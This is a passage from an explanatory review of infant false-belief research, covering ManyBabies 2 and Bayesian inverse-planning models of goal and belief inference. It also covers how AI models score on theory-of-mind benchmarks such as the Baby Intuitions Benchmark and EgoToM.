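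Powell and colleagues saw a hint of a link between helping and looking time in their first group of infants, but not in their larger second group.

The lack of correlations counts against the claim that all the tasks reveal a single early grasp of belief. It is weaker evidence that infants have no such grasp, because measures from one or two trials with a two-year-old are very noisy, and two noisy measures correlate poorly even if the same ability affects both.

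### How the original authors replied

In 2018, Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate published a joint commentary on the failed replications. The two-lab team cites it when discussing how few of the failed studies closely followed the original procedure, and how often participants had failed to look ahead correctly even in warm-up trials. Both points matter for the anticipatory-looking studies but do little to explain the third-box result or the failure with requests. In the title of their reply to the commentary, Diane Poulin-Dubois and 14 colleagues answered the question of whether infants understand false beliefs with "We don't know yet".

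Differences in procedure are a less convincing explanation for Powell's looking-time results, since the second version followed Onishi and Baillargeon's advice. Powell and colleagues also reject the suggestion that researchers fail to replicate findings because they are inexperienced or want to prove the findings false. They had long experience of testing infants, and they had planned to build on the original work by comparing infants' scores across tasks. They accept that small differences in the equipment or the infants they recruited might have affected the results.

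By 2021, two of the 2007 study's three authors had publicly withdrawn their support for it as evidence. They did not withdraw the wider claim that infants track what others have seen, which they think other methods may support. Supporters and critics of the early findings also agreed to design a new experiment together.

### ManyBabies 2: a bear looks for a mouse

*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of this collaboration, called ManyBabies 2. Baillargeon, Southgate, Kovács, Perner, Powell and Rakoczy are among the co-authors. The group started with knowledge and ignorance because there is little point in testing whether a method reveals false-belief attribution until it has been shown to reveal something simpler.

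The study used a new cartoon in which a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one of its two lower exits, and hides in the box beside that exit. The bear watches and then follows it into the tunnel. The bear is out of sight for four seconds, while an eye-tracker or webcam records which exit the viewer looks at. In the first four trials, the bear always knows where the mouse is and comes out on the mouse's side.

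In the test trials, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. In the knowledge trial, the bear sees the mouse go into the first box, leaves briefly while nothing happens, and comes back in time to see the mouse move. In the ignorance trial, the bear sees the mouse enter the tunnel but turns away before the mouse comes out, and returns only when the mouse is in the second box. The bear then enters the tunnel and the picture freezes, so viewers never learn where the bear goes. The main analysis used only the first test trial each person saw.

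A viewer who tracks what the bear has seen should look towards the mouse's exit more in the knowledge trial than in the ignorance trial. A viewer who considers only the bear's goal and the mouse's real location should look towards the exit equally in both.

Forty-seven laboratories contributed data, and the analysis included 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The study excluded about 36% of the toddlers tested, compared with 69% in the two-lab replication, so the new cartoon largely solved the problem of infants who provide no usable looks.

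### What a Bayes factor measures

Schuwerk and colleagues used Bayes factors to measure the strength of their evidence. A Bayes factor compares two statistical models by asking how probable each makes the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if the conditions differ ÷ probability of the data if they do not

A factor of 1 favours neither model. The study treated factors above 3 as substantial evidence of a difference and factors above 10 as strong evidence, with factors below 1/3 and 1/10 being substantial and strong evidence against one, respectively. If the two models start out equally likely, a factor of 2.4 implies a 71% chance of a difference, and a factor of 21.2 implies a 95% chance. The models allowed for a difference in either direction, so a high factor does not mean that the researchers' prediction was correct.

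### Results for goals, knowledge and ignorance

In two pilot studies, about 68% of toddlers' first looks and 69% of adults' went to the correct exit when the bear knew where the mouse was. In the last of the main study's four goal trials, both groups looked to the correct exit more than chance would predict, with Bayes factors above 1000. The percentages below are model estimates of the share of looking time at the two exits that went to the exit on the mouse's side.

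| | Toddlers | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Last goal trial | 62% | 76% |
| Knowledge trial | 56% | 58% |
| Ignorance trial | 66% | 38% |
| Bayes factor for knowledge against ignorance, looking time | 21.2 | Above 1000 |
| Bayes factor for knowledge against ignorance, first look | 2.4 | Above 1000 |

As the researchers predicted, adults looked more towards the mouse when the bear knew where it was, and more towards the empty side when the bear did not. The evidence from toddlers' first looks was inconclusive. Their looking times differed clearly between conditions, but in the opposite direction from the adults'. They looked more towards the mouse when the bear had not seen it hide. Older toddlers did not do clearly better than younger ones.

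The same toddlers therefore passed the goal test but failed the knowledge test. This result is only partly explained by supposing that they considered just goals and reality. An observer who did that would look towards the mouse whether or not the bear had seen it, as the toddlers did, but would look equally often in both conditions, which the toddlers did not.

The evidence that toddlers read the bear's goal also has a weakness, because the mouse had just come out of the exit the bear was about to use. A toddler who kept looking at where the mouse had gone would have passed the goal trials without predicting anything about the bear. The analysis counted looks at the tunnel exits instead of the boxes, which reduces but does not remove this problem.

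### Why did toddlers look more when the bear was ignorant?

The manuscript in Zimmer's dissertation discusses several possible reasons, all proposed after the results were in. One is that toddlers may have been bored, because the knowledge trial was the fifth in a row in which the bear watched the mouse hide and then followed it, whereas the ignorance trial showed something new. The goal trials offer some support for this. Toddlers' looking towards the correct exit fell by about five percentage points from one trial to the next, and the 56% in the knowledge trial is roughly what we would expect if that decline had continued. Adults' looking towards the correct exit rose over the same trials.

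If this explanation is right, the toddlers noticed something different about the ignorance trial. They may have noticed that the bear had not seen the mouse hide, or only that it was away for longer.

A second possibility is that toddlers could not follow both animals at once. While the mouse moved between boxes, adults shifted their gaze between it and the bear about 2.5 times on average, and more often when the bear was watching. Toddlers shifted only about 1.3 times and mostly watched the mouse. If they paid little attention to the bear, they would have had trouble registering what it saw. This would help explain why they failed to distinguish knowledge from ignorance, but not why they looked more towards the mouse when the bear was ignorant.

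The time between the mouse first hiding and the bear entering the tunnel was also slightly longer in the ignorance trial, so toddlers may have forgotten the first box and remembered only the second. On a more generous interpretation, they may have understood the bear's ignorance and expected the mouse to signal where it was so that the game could go on. The data do not directly support this idea, but researchers could test it by making the animals less friendly.

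The researchers ruled out some explanations. Toddlers showed the same odd pattern whether or not they had looked ahead correctly in the goal trials, and a habit of looking to the same side as in the previous trial did not explain it.

### What the study leaves open

Schuwerk and colleagues warn against concluding that toddlers can't tell knowledge from ignorance. They designed the two test trials to match a future false-belief experiment, but a simpler trial could, for example, keep the bear in place throughout and block its view with a screen. Their result also conflicts with the informing experiment, in which two-year-olds treated a man who had missed a move differently from one who had seen it. That experiment was far smaller, but it gave the children a reason to care what he knew.

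The study did not test false belief, but it weakens the argument that looking tasks reveal an early grasp of ignorance, even if not of belief. Powell and colleagues had suggested something like this to explain why some findings replicate better than others.

In the next stage, the bear will have a false belief about which box the mouse is in. Adults looked more towards the empty side even when the bear simply didn't know where the mouse was, so with only two boxes, looking there would not show that they attribute a false belief to the bear.

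In February 2026, Lancaster University's repository still listed the study as a preprint. A follow-up project, MB2P, is using looking time and pupil size to examine how toddlers react *after* they see where the bear goes. These measures do not require a toddler to predict anything within four seconds, and Dörrenberg and colleagues got their few positive results with them.

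## Formal models: inferring goals with and without beliefs

Most infant experiments test only the direction of an effect, such as whether infants look longer when a mistaken woman reaches to the right place. Cognitive scientists have also modeled the two ways of reading actions mathematically, to calculate how confident an observer should be in each explanation of what someone did. They call this method inverse planning. In ordinary planning, a person chooses an action to reach a goal, as when a woman who wants tea goes to the cupboard where the tea is. In inverse planning, an observer sees her go to a cupboard and works out which goals would have made that sensible.

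### From costs to probabilities

The observer first has to work out how likely she would be to go to each cupboard if she wanted tea. The models derive this from costs. Suppose she is standing between two cupboards, each two steps away, and the tea is in the right-hand one. Going right costs her two steps. Going left first costs six, because she has to come back. A perfectly efficient person would always go right, but real people get distracted, so the models only assume that cheaper actions are more likely:

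P(action) = exp(−β × cost of that action) ÷ the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all available actions

Here β measures how reliably the agent picks the most efficient option. She is equally likely to go either way if β is 0, but goes right 90% of the time if it is 0.55 and 98% of the time if it is 1. The model applies the principle of efficiency with some allowance for error.

### The two formulas

An observer who considers only goals can now apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities in the light of evidence:

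P(goal | action, world) ∝ P(action | goal, world) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability of each goal, given what the agent did and how things really are. P(action | goal, world) is the probability we just derived from costs. P(goal) is how probable the observer thought each goal was beforehand. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right side for every possible goal and then scales the results to add up to 100%.

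*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) presented this model as a formal version of the teleological stance. The formula has no term for the agent's beliefs. The same researchers had published a forerunner, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, in 2005.

The second formula adds beliefs:

P(goal, belief | action, what the agent saw) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(belief | what the agent saw) × P(goal)

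The observer now compares combinations of a goal and a belief. In the first term, the effort each action takes depends on the situation as the agent believes it to be. If she thinks the tea is on the left, going left counts as the easiest way to get it, wherever it really is. The second term is the probability that she has a particular belief, given what she has seen. The real situation affects her choice only through what she has seen of it. For example, if someone moved the tea while she was in another room, her belief about where it is is probably out of date.

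As Baker and colleagues point out, the goal-only model is a special case of the more general one. If the agent can see everything, her beliefs always match reality and the two formulas give the same answer. This fits Csibra and Gergely's idea that a child who starts to consider beliefs keeps the old rule and changes what goes into it. But this doesn't show that children develop in that order.

### Tea, coffee and a swap

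Suppose tea used to be in the left cupboard and coffee in the right, but someone has swapped them. A woman comes into the kitchen, and an observer who knows about the swap thinks there is an 80% chance that she wants tea and a 20% chance that she wants coffee. There is a 90% chance that she doesn't know about the swap, and a 90% chance that she heads for the cupboard where she thinks her drink is. She goes to the left cupboard.

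A goal-only observer reasons that the tea is on the right, so she would go left only 10% of the time if she wanted it. That gives tea a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Coffee gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that she wants tea is therefore 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 31%.

An observer who considers the agent's beliefs compares four possibilities. For each one, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the goal, the belief and the action.

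| She wants | She knows about the swap | Calculation | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | No | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.648 | 93.6% |
| Tea | Yes | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.008 | 1.2% |
| Coffee | No | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.018 | 2.6% |
| Coffee | Yes | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.018 | 2.6% |

The two tea rows add up to about 95%. Both observers know where everything is and saw the same action, but one concludes that she probably wants coffee and the other is almost sure that she wants tea. The second observer has also learned about her beliefs, since the chance that she doesn't know about the swap has gone up from 90% to 96%.

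Now suppose she opens the left cupboard, sees the coffee, shuts the door and goes right. The observer who considers beliefs becomes 99% sure that she wants tea. The goal-only observer is back at 80%, because her moves left and right cancel out. That observer could do better by assuming that people sometimes change their goals, and conclude that she wanted coffee at first and then tea. But then the fact that she changed her mind just as she saw the coffee would be a coincidence.

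The calculation in this example requires only a "belief" in a modest sense: a record that can differ from reality and that determines what the woman does. An observer could also reach 95% by tracking where she last encountered the tea, as in Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind. A good fit to the second formula is therefore evidence against pure goal reading, but not evidence that the observer has a full concept of belief.

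### Why average accuracy hides the difference

In the tea example, considering beliefs changes the answer completely. Over a large number of ordinary actions, it hardly matters.

Suppose two observers know what people want and have to predict which of two places they will go to. People act on their beliefs 90% of the time, and 5% of their beliefs are false. An observer who knows what people believe is right 90% of the time. A goal-only observer always predicts the real location. This observer is right 90% of the time when people's beliefs are true, but only 10% of the time when they are false, because the prediction then comes true only if someone slips up:

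0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

The goal-only observer therefore scores 86%, just four points lower. In 1,000 cases, that is a difference of 40 answers, all from the 50 cases in which someone was mistaken. The observer that considers beliefs gets 45 of those 50 right, and the goal-only observer gets 5. If only 1% of beliefs were false, the overall scores would be 90% and 89.2%, and telling the observers apart would take a very large test. Scoring the false-belief cases separately is a better way to find out whether an observer considers beliefs.

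### How well the models match adults' judgements

To test the goal-only model, Baker and colleagues showed 16 adults animations of "aliens" moving through simple mazes towards one of three marked places. The animations paused at various points, and people rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If an alien went around the wall instead of through the gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for the place the gap led to most directly. The formula predicts this, because going around would have been an inefficient way to get there.

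The best version of the model allowed the alien to change its goal occasionally. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. However, a crude rule that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards scored 0.96. The rule failed in a few cases where the alien's latest move was equally consistent with two goals. People remembered that the alien had earlier gone around the gap and rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the rule's ratings for the two were about equal. In a second experiment, people judged in hindsight what the alien's goal had been earlier on its path. The correlations were 0.95 for the model with changing goals, 0.91 for the crude rule and 0.57 for the model with a fixed goal.

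A goal-only model can also do well on tests based on infant experiments. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a computer model is given eight examples of an agent's behaviour and must then judge which of two further events is more plausible. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a model that uses the examples to estimate which object an agent prefers and how efficient it is. As a result, the model, like infants, stops predicting efficient behaviour from an agent that has behaved erratically. It was right between 95% and 99.7% of the time, depending on the task. On the preference task, three neural networks did no better than guessing. The model has no variable for beliefs, although the paper's title mentions theory of mind. It assumes that the agent already knows, for example, which objects are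 out of reach. These goal tests therefore do not require belief attribution, at least for a model with the right rules built in.

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) went on to model beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a model of this kind on stories about food trucks. In one, a student leaves his office for lunch. There are three trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but he walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

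People judge that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck would be there, although it never appears in the scene. If he had known where the trucks were, his walk around the building would have been pointless.

The researchers compared the full model with two versions that each lacked one component, and with a set of cues such as whether the student moved towards a truck. The first two columns of numbers show how well each model's predictions correlated with people's ratings across 73 scenarios. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which people could not see where three food carts were and had to work out the locations from the path of someone who could see them.

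| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Where the carts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Beliefs always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Actions cost nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second model fails to predict ratings of belief because it cannot represent false beliefs. More interestingly, it is also worse at predicting ratings of desire. To work out what people think the student wants, we have to consider what they think he believed. The third row shows that efficiency matters just as much, because the student's detour reveals a strong desire only if walking takes effort.

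The movement cues predicted ratings of belief about as well as the full model did. But the researchers had to fit the cues to people's answers separately in each experiment, using 10 adjustable weights in the first and 48 in the second. Most of the cues' predictions in the first experiment also fell into two clusters, which missed the finer differences between scenarios.

Adults in these experiments were asked directly about beliefs and desires, so the results don't show that people consider beliefs without being asked. The analysis also left out five scenarios in which no rational agent would have acted as the student did. Baker and colleagues intend the model to describe what people infer, not how they infer it.

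### Comparing models of infants' choices

In *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013) used inverse planning to predict what 10-month-olds would do if they considered what others know. The infants watched a lion puppet repeatedly take one of two toys, say a duck rather than a flower, through an opening in a wall. Doors then blocked both toys. One elephant puppet lifted the door in front of the duck, and another lifted the one in front of the flower. Each time, the lion took the toy behind the open door. The infants then reached for one of the elephants.

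There were three groups of 30 infants. In the first, the elephants had been there when the lion showed its preference, and 24 infants chose the elephant that gave the lion access to the duck. In the second, the elephants had been away then, and 14 infants chose that elephant. In the third, the elephants had been watching, but the lion had had only one toy to take, so it had shown no preference. Here too, 14 infants chose the elephant that gave access to the toy the lion had taken.

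In the full mentalistic model, infants infer what the lion prefers, whether the elephants know this, and whether each elephant means to help. The model predicts that about 75% of the first group will choose the helpful elephant and that the other groups will choose at random. In a simpler model, infants assume that everyone knows what the lion prefers, as they themselves do. This model predicts 75% in each of the first two groups. In a third model, infants take any toy the lion grasps to be its goal, which would lead about 80% of every group to favour the same elephant.

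The data were 187 times more probable under the full model than under the one in which everyone knows the lion's preference. That figure depends on the exact prediction of 75%. When Hamlin and colleagues assumed only that more than half the infants would choose the helpful elephant, the ratio fell to 5.8. If both models start out equally likely, a ratio of 5.8 gives the full model a probability of about 85%. The two models make different predictions only for the second group, so this comparison depends entirely on how 30 infants chose.

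If the result holds up, it is evidence that infants distinguish helpers who know from helpers who don't. None of the elephants was mistaken about what the lion wanted, so the result is not evidence that infants attribute false beliefs. Knowledge-first theorists would expect the same result.

Infants also may not reliably reach for helpers. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, tried to replicate a 2007 study in which infants preferred a character that helped another. Despite detailed advice from Hamlin, only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* lists this and four other failures. It did find a preference for helpers when it measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for, and it suggests that looking may be the more sensitive measure. None of these results directly tests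 the 2013 experiment, but that experiment relied on reaching. Its Bayes factors show which model best explains the choices of its 90 infants, not whether another 90 would choose the same way.

### One action, many explanations

When the woman in the kitchen goes left, there are two good explanations. She may want tea and not know about the swap, or she may want coffee and know about it. She is 90% likely to go left in either case, so the action gives the observer no reason to prefer one explanation over the other. The observer favours the first because tea was already the more likely goal and the woman had probably missed the swap.

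*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which scores how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. The paper proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. Watching the person for longer doesn't help identify the reward function, because the result holds even if we know what the person would do in every possible situation.

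Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the woman wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. Another is that whatever she does at each moment is what she wants to do. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which she wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action for getting it. To rule these out, an observer has to make assumptions about what people want or how they plan, and those assumptions cannot be derived from behaviour alone.

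The principle of efficiency is an assumption of this kind. Anyone who uses inverse planning assumes that people do roughly what would get them what they want if their beliefs were true, which rules out the perfectly bad planner. Armstrong and Mindermann mention false beliefs as one reason human behaviour departs from rationality. In the joint model, a false belief can explain an action that looks irrational, so the observer can still assume that the agent is efficient. However, the observer must now choose between many pairs of goals and beliefs.

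Evidence of what the agent saw narrows the possible explanations. If the observer is certain that the woman watched the swap, her going left makes it only 31% likely that she wants tea, as in the goal-only model. If the observer is certain that she missed it, the probability is 97%. If the observer thinks the two are equally likely, the probability stays at 80%, so her action reveals nothing about whether she wants tea. This is why it matters so much in the infant experiments whether a woman is behind a curtain or a set of doors. In the food-truck model, the student notices whatever is in his line of sight and updates his beliefs accordingly.

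Such evidence helps only if the observer is right about how seeing leads to believing. The woman might have watched the swap and forgotten it, or missed it and heard about it from her husband. Her later behaviour can help show what she believes, as it did when she looked at the coffee and turned away.

The problem remains in recent work. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) accept that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states. They trained a network to infer beliefs using the true beliefs of simulated pedestrians as labels, and they explicitly do not claim that behaviour alone would have been enough.

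### Building the models from language

A practical drawback of inverse planning is that researchers have usually had to write each model by hand, specifying the layout of the scene, the available actions, their costs, and what the agent might want or believe. A model written for food trucks can't be reused for a kitchen. Doering and colleagues add that the models can perform badly when real behaviour violates their assumptions.

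In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) gave this job to an AI model. Their system, LIRAS, takes a written description of a situation and a series of pictures. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model that processes text and images, writes code for the environment and the agent's possible goals and beliefs, and converts the pictures into a sequence of states. A separate program then works out which mental states best explain the agent's actions, using the same kind of calculation as in the tea example.

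On the food-truck scenarios, LIRAS's answers correlated with people's ratings at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small model that wrote the code for LIRAS, scored 0.01 and 0.23 by itself. It did no better when it had to answer from that code without the separate inference program. It could therefore describe the situation well enough for LIRAS to use, but could not do the inference. OpenAI's o3, a much larger reasoning model that was among the best available in 2025, scored 0.52 and 0.45 when asked directly.

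LIRAS did not outperform o3 on every task. In puzzles where a player collects keys to reach a gem, o3 matched LIRAS on most versions but fell behind, at 0.52 against 0.75, when the instructions said that one key could open several doors. o3 was slightly better at judging how hard an astronaut found different kinds of terrain to cross. Newer models may have closed some of the gap. LIRAS works only in simple settings. It reads pictures of grids one square at a time, and its instructions have to spell out things that people take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through a building. Ying and colleagues also tried AutoToM, which builds Bayesian models from text, but the AI-written picture descriptions they gave it contained too many errors for it to reason from.

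LIRAS also chooses between the two formulas. If the description implies that the agent can see everything, the system leaves beliefs out, since they would always match the facts. This saves computation without reducing accuracy if the agent does know the facts. But if the AI model misinterprets the description and wrongly leaves beliefs out, LIRAS will make the same mistake as the goal-only observer in the kitchen, even if the rest of the calculation is correct.

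## Testing AI models on goals and beliefs

The designers of an inverse-planning model decide whether it has a variable for beliefs. A neural network learns from examples, so researchers have to test it to find out how it handles beliefs. Some early tests used displays that psychologists made for infants.

### Networks and infants watching the same cartoons

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns several infant experiments into cartoons of simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. Eight clips show a shape behaving consistently, then a ninth shows an ending that either fits this behaviour or doesn't. The preference task is a version of Woodward's two-toy experiment. The shape keeps going to the same one of two objects, in roughly the same place, and then the objects swap places.

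The researchers measured surprise by prediction error, since networks don't have looking times. They trained some networks to predict the shape's next move and another to predict the next frame of video, and recorded the largest error each made during the ending. A network got an episode right if its error was larger for the unexpected ending, so guessing would score 50%. The benchmark includes 28,000 simpler episodes for training, all with expected endings. The test episodes combine the elements of these episodes in new ways. For example, shapes in the training episodes choose between objects right next to them, but in the test they have to cross the grid.

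The three main networks were nearly perfect at predicting that a shape would take an efficient path to an object, but bad at predicting which object it would go to. Two did no better than guessing, mostly because they predicted that the shape would go to the closer object. The third was right only 26% of the time, because it predicted that the shape would return to the same place. A network can therefore learn that agents take short paths without learning a particular agent's goal.

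In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed the cartoons to 11-month-olds over Zoom. In both experiments, infants looked longer when the shape switched to the other object and when it took a detour that was no longer necessary. The result for the object switch was only just statistically significant each time. On the other four tasks, infants' looking times did not differ reliably between the two endings.

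The paper concludes that the networks lack principles that infants have. That conclusion is fair for the preference task, but the infants' results on the whole benchmark are an unreliable standard. When the researchers calculated how closely each network's pattern of surprise matched the infants', a hypothetical model that was never surprised matched more closely than all three networks did.

The Bayesian model built by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues solved almost the whole benchmark, but its task was easier because it received the positions of the shapes and barriers directly instead of having to find them in a video. The model rated an ending as implausible if the ending changed its estimate of the shape's goal or efficiency, or if the movement was improbable under any of its hypotheses.

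Later networks did better without this help. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions*, Hein and Diepold (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, on the same videos. The table compares it with the earlier models and with the infants in the larger of the two experiments.

| Task | Did infants look longer at the unexpected ending? | Three early networks (2021) | Bayesian model (2022) | Video transformer (2023) |
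|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps to its preferred object | Yes | 26–48% | 99.7% | 82% |
| Preferences belong to particular agents | No clear difference | 48–50% | 99% | 49% |
| Agent switches objects only if its favourite is out of reach | No clear difference | 74–82% | 99.7% | 90% |
| Efficient agent stays efficient | Yes | 95–99.5% | 96% | 98% |
| No efficiency expected of an agent that was inefficient before | No clear difference | 50–74% | 97% | 30% |
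| Agent fetches a key only when it needs one | No clear difference | 67–80% | 98.5% | 93% |

The transformer's 93% on the last task overstates its ability. In 47% of cases it predicted, at least in part, that the shape's first step would land on the key, although the key was usually far away. In the training videos, the key had always been next to the shape. Hein and Diepold found this error by examining the network's individual predictions; the score alone would not have revealed it. *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) describes another network, which set new records on three of the benchmark's five groups of tasks and could link preferences to particular agents.

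Like the displays shown to infants, these tasks never involve an agent that is wrong about anything. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the next step is a benchmark on what agents perceive and believe.

### Early false-belief tests

The design of the networks in the 2021 study was based on ToMnet, which Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2018. ToMnet learned to predict the behavior of simulated agents from observations of them moving around small grids. In its false-belief test, objects sometimes swapped places, either in or out of the agent's sight. ToMnet's predictions took account of whether the agent could see the swap. When it couldn't, ToMnet tended to predict that the agent would carry on as before.

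An observer that considers beliefs would show this pattern. However, Gandhi and colleagues point out that ToMnet's test episodes were the same kind as its training episodes, so it is hard to tell how general its understanding was. It might have learned only how far away a swap has to be before these particular agents ignore it. Similar networks failed the preference task, which gives some support to this suspicion.

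Researchers then tested language models on false-belief stories. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that some models did well on them. In one story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Tomer Ullman replied that small changes made a model fail. When the bag was transparent, for example, the model still answered that she thought it contained chocolate. Kosinski's 2024 version of the study added matched control stories in which the character was not mistaken, and counted a task as solved only if the model got every version right. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. The same year, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did as well as people on false-belief stories, though not on every social task they tried.

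GPT-4 is out of date, but Ullman's objection still applies to new models. Their training data includes many versions of these stories and much discussion of them, so they may complete a familiar story from memory. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) offers one way to reduce this risk. It turns infant and child experiments, including false-belief tests, into tasks for small language models trained on text such as caregivers' conversations with children. That text is less likely to include discussion of the tests, but the models have also learned much less about everything else.

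### Goals and beliefs in first-person video

*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, March 2025) is a test that scores goals and beliefs separately, using clips from head-mounted cameras that people wore during housework, repairs, hobbies and other everyday activities. Each clip stops when the wearer is about to move on to something else. A model then chooses the wearer's goal from three options, or the wearer's belief or next actions from four. The test has 351 goal questions, 334 belief questions and 354 action questions, based on 785 clips.

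The researchers gave an AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, a written record of everything the camera wearer did in the clip, including what came after the stopping point. The model then generated the wearer's goal, three actions that followed and a belief that would explain them. No one asked the wearers what they believed. In one clip of someone building a computer, the correct belief is that the assembly needs more components.

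GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong options using only the record up to the stopping point. For goals, it proposed other things the wearer might be trying to do. For beliefs, it started from the wearer's true goal and proposed other beliefs that someone pursuing that goal could have. The researchers then removed questions that models could answer without the video and checked the rest by hand.

Most models got more than 80% of the goal questions right when they had enough context, but the best scored only a little over 50% on questions about beliefs and actions. *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added results for newer models in March 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025, scored 86.0% on goals and 46.7% on beliefs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 86.9% on goals and 35.6% on beliefs. People scored 88% on goals and 72% on beliefs, according to figures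 Liu and colleagues read off the charts in the original paper.

Goal questions have fewer options, so guessing alone would produce part of this gap. If someone knows the answers to some questions and guesses the rest at random, we can estimate the share they know:

Share known = (score − chance) ÷ (100% − chance)

Chance is 33.3% for goals and 25% for the other two. Gemini's score on beliefs becomes (46.7 − 25) ÷ 75, or about 29%.

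| | Goals | Beliefs | Next actions | Goals, corrected | Beliefs, corrected | Actions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 72% | 78% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 46.7% | 40.1% | 79% | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 35.6% | 31.1% | 80% | 14% | 8% |

Liu and colleagues also tested a Qwen2.5-VL model with about ten times as many parameters. It did no better on goals, at 87.0%, but reached 43.6% on beliefs. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, both from late 2025, scored 51.3% on beliefs, or 35% after correction. Newer and larger models have therefore scored higher on beliefs. Far more capable models have come out since, and we can't tell from these figures how they would do.

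### What else could explain the gap

The results don't show that these models can read goals but not beliefs, because the belief questions are harder, mainly due to how GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong options. In one clip, the right answer is that the wearer wants to collect and organise bundles of wheat, and a model can reject the wrong goals by getting a general idea of what is going on. In the belief questions, all four options fit the goal, so the model has to notice details, for example that someone repairing a lawn mower checked the oil a minute ago and so probably doesn't think the oil is low.

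This difference may matter because people also do worse on beliefs than on goals, with their corrected score falling from 82% to 63%. Gemini's score falls much further, from 79% to 29%, so question difficulty cannot fully explain the drop unless something about the belief questions is harder for models in particular.

One of two likely explanations is the removal of questions that models could answer without the video. The researchers removed a question if either GPT-4 Turbo or a Llama model answered it correctly in all three attempts. On the remaining questions, a language model that hasn't seen the video tends to choose wrong answers. Without any video, GPT-4 Turbo scored 15% on goals, 18% on beliefs and 6% on actions, all well below chance. No questions were removed because people could answer them without the video. Newer models may tend to choose the same wrong answers, in which case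 the correction for guessing would also lower their scores too much.

The screening also applied to goals, but models overcame it there. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose by 68 percentage points on goals and 27 on beliefs when it received the whole video up to the stopping point. The video must have helped much less with beliefs, which suggests the other explanation, that the models miss what they need to see. Gemini received 24 frames spread evenly over at least two and a half minutes, or at most about one every six seconds. A glance into an oil tank could easily fall between two frames. People watched only the last 5 or 30 seconds, but they saw continuous video.

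There is some evidence for this. GPT-4 Turbo scored 53% on beliefs with the last 30 seconds of video and 45% with the longer video. Another model scored 54% with only the last frame and 46% with the longer video. The longer video spreads a fixed number of frames more thinly, but the extra footage should not otherwise make a belief harder to work out. *BabyVision* (2026) also found that models of the time were consistently weaker than people at basic visual tasks that children can do, such as tracking and telling similar things apart.

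The human figures come from four people, all Meta employees, who answered 225 of the questions between them. If about 75 of those were on beliefs, their score of 72% has a margin of error of roughly ten points. That margin is too small to account for the 25-point difference from Gemini, but four employees are a poor guide to how well people in general would do.

A bigger problem for our purposes is that most of the beliefs in EgoToM need not be false. Typical ones are that a job is unfinished or that the food needs more cooking, which is usually true. A model could answer by working out the real state of the task, without considering what the wearer thinks. It could also predict what the wearer will do next and pick the belief that fits, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote the belief in each wrong answer option together with matching actions. Models tended to get belief and action questions about the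 same clip right or wrong together, as we would expect if they did something like this.

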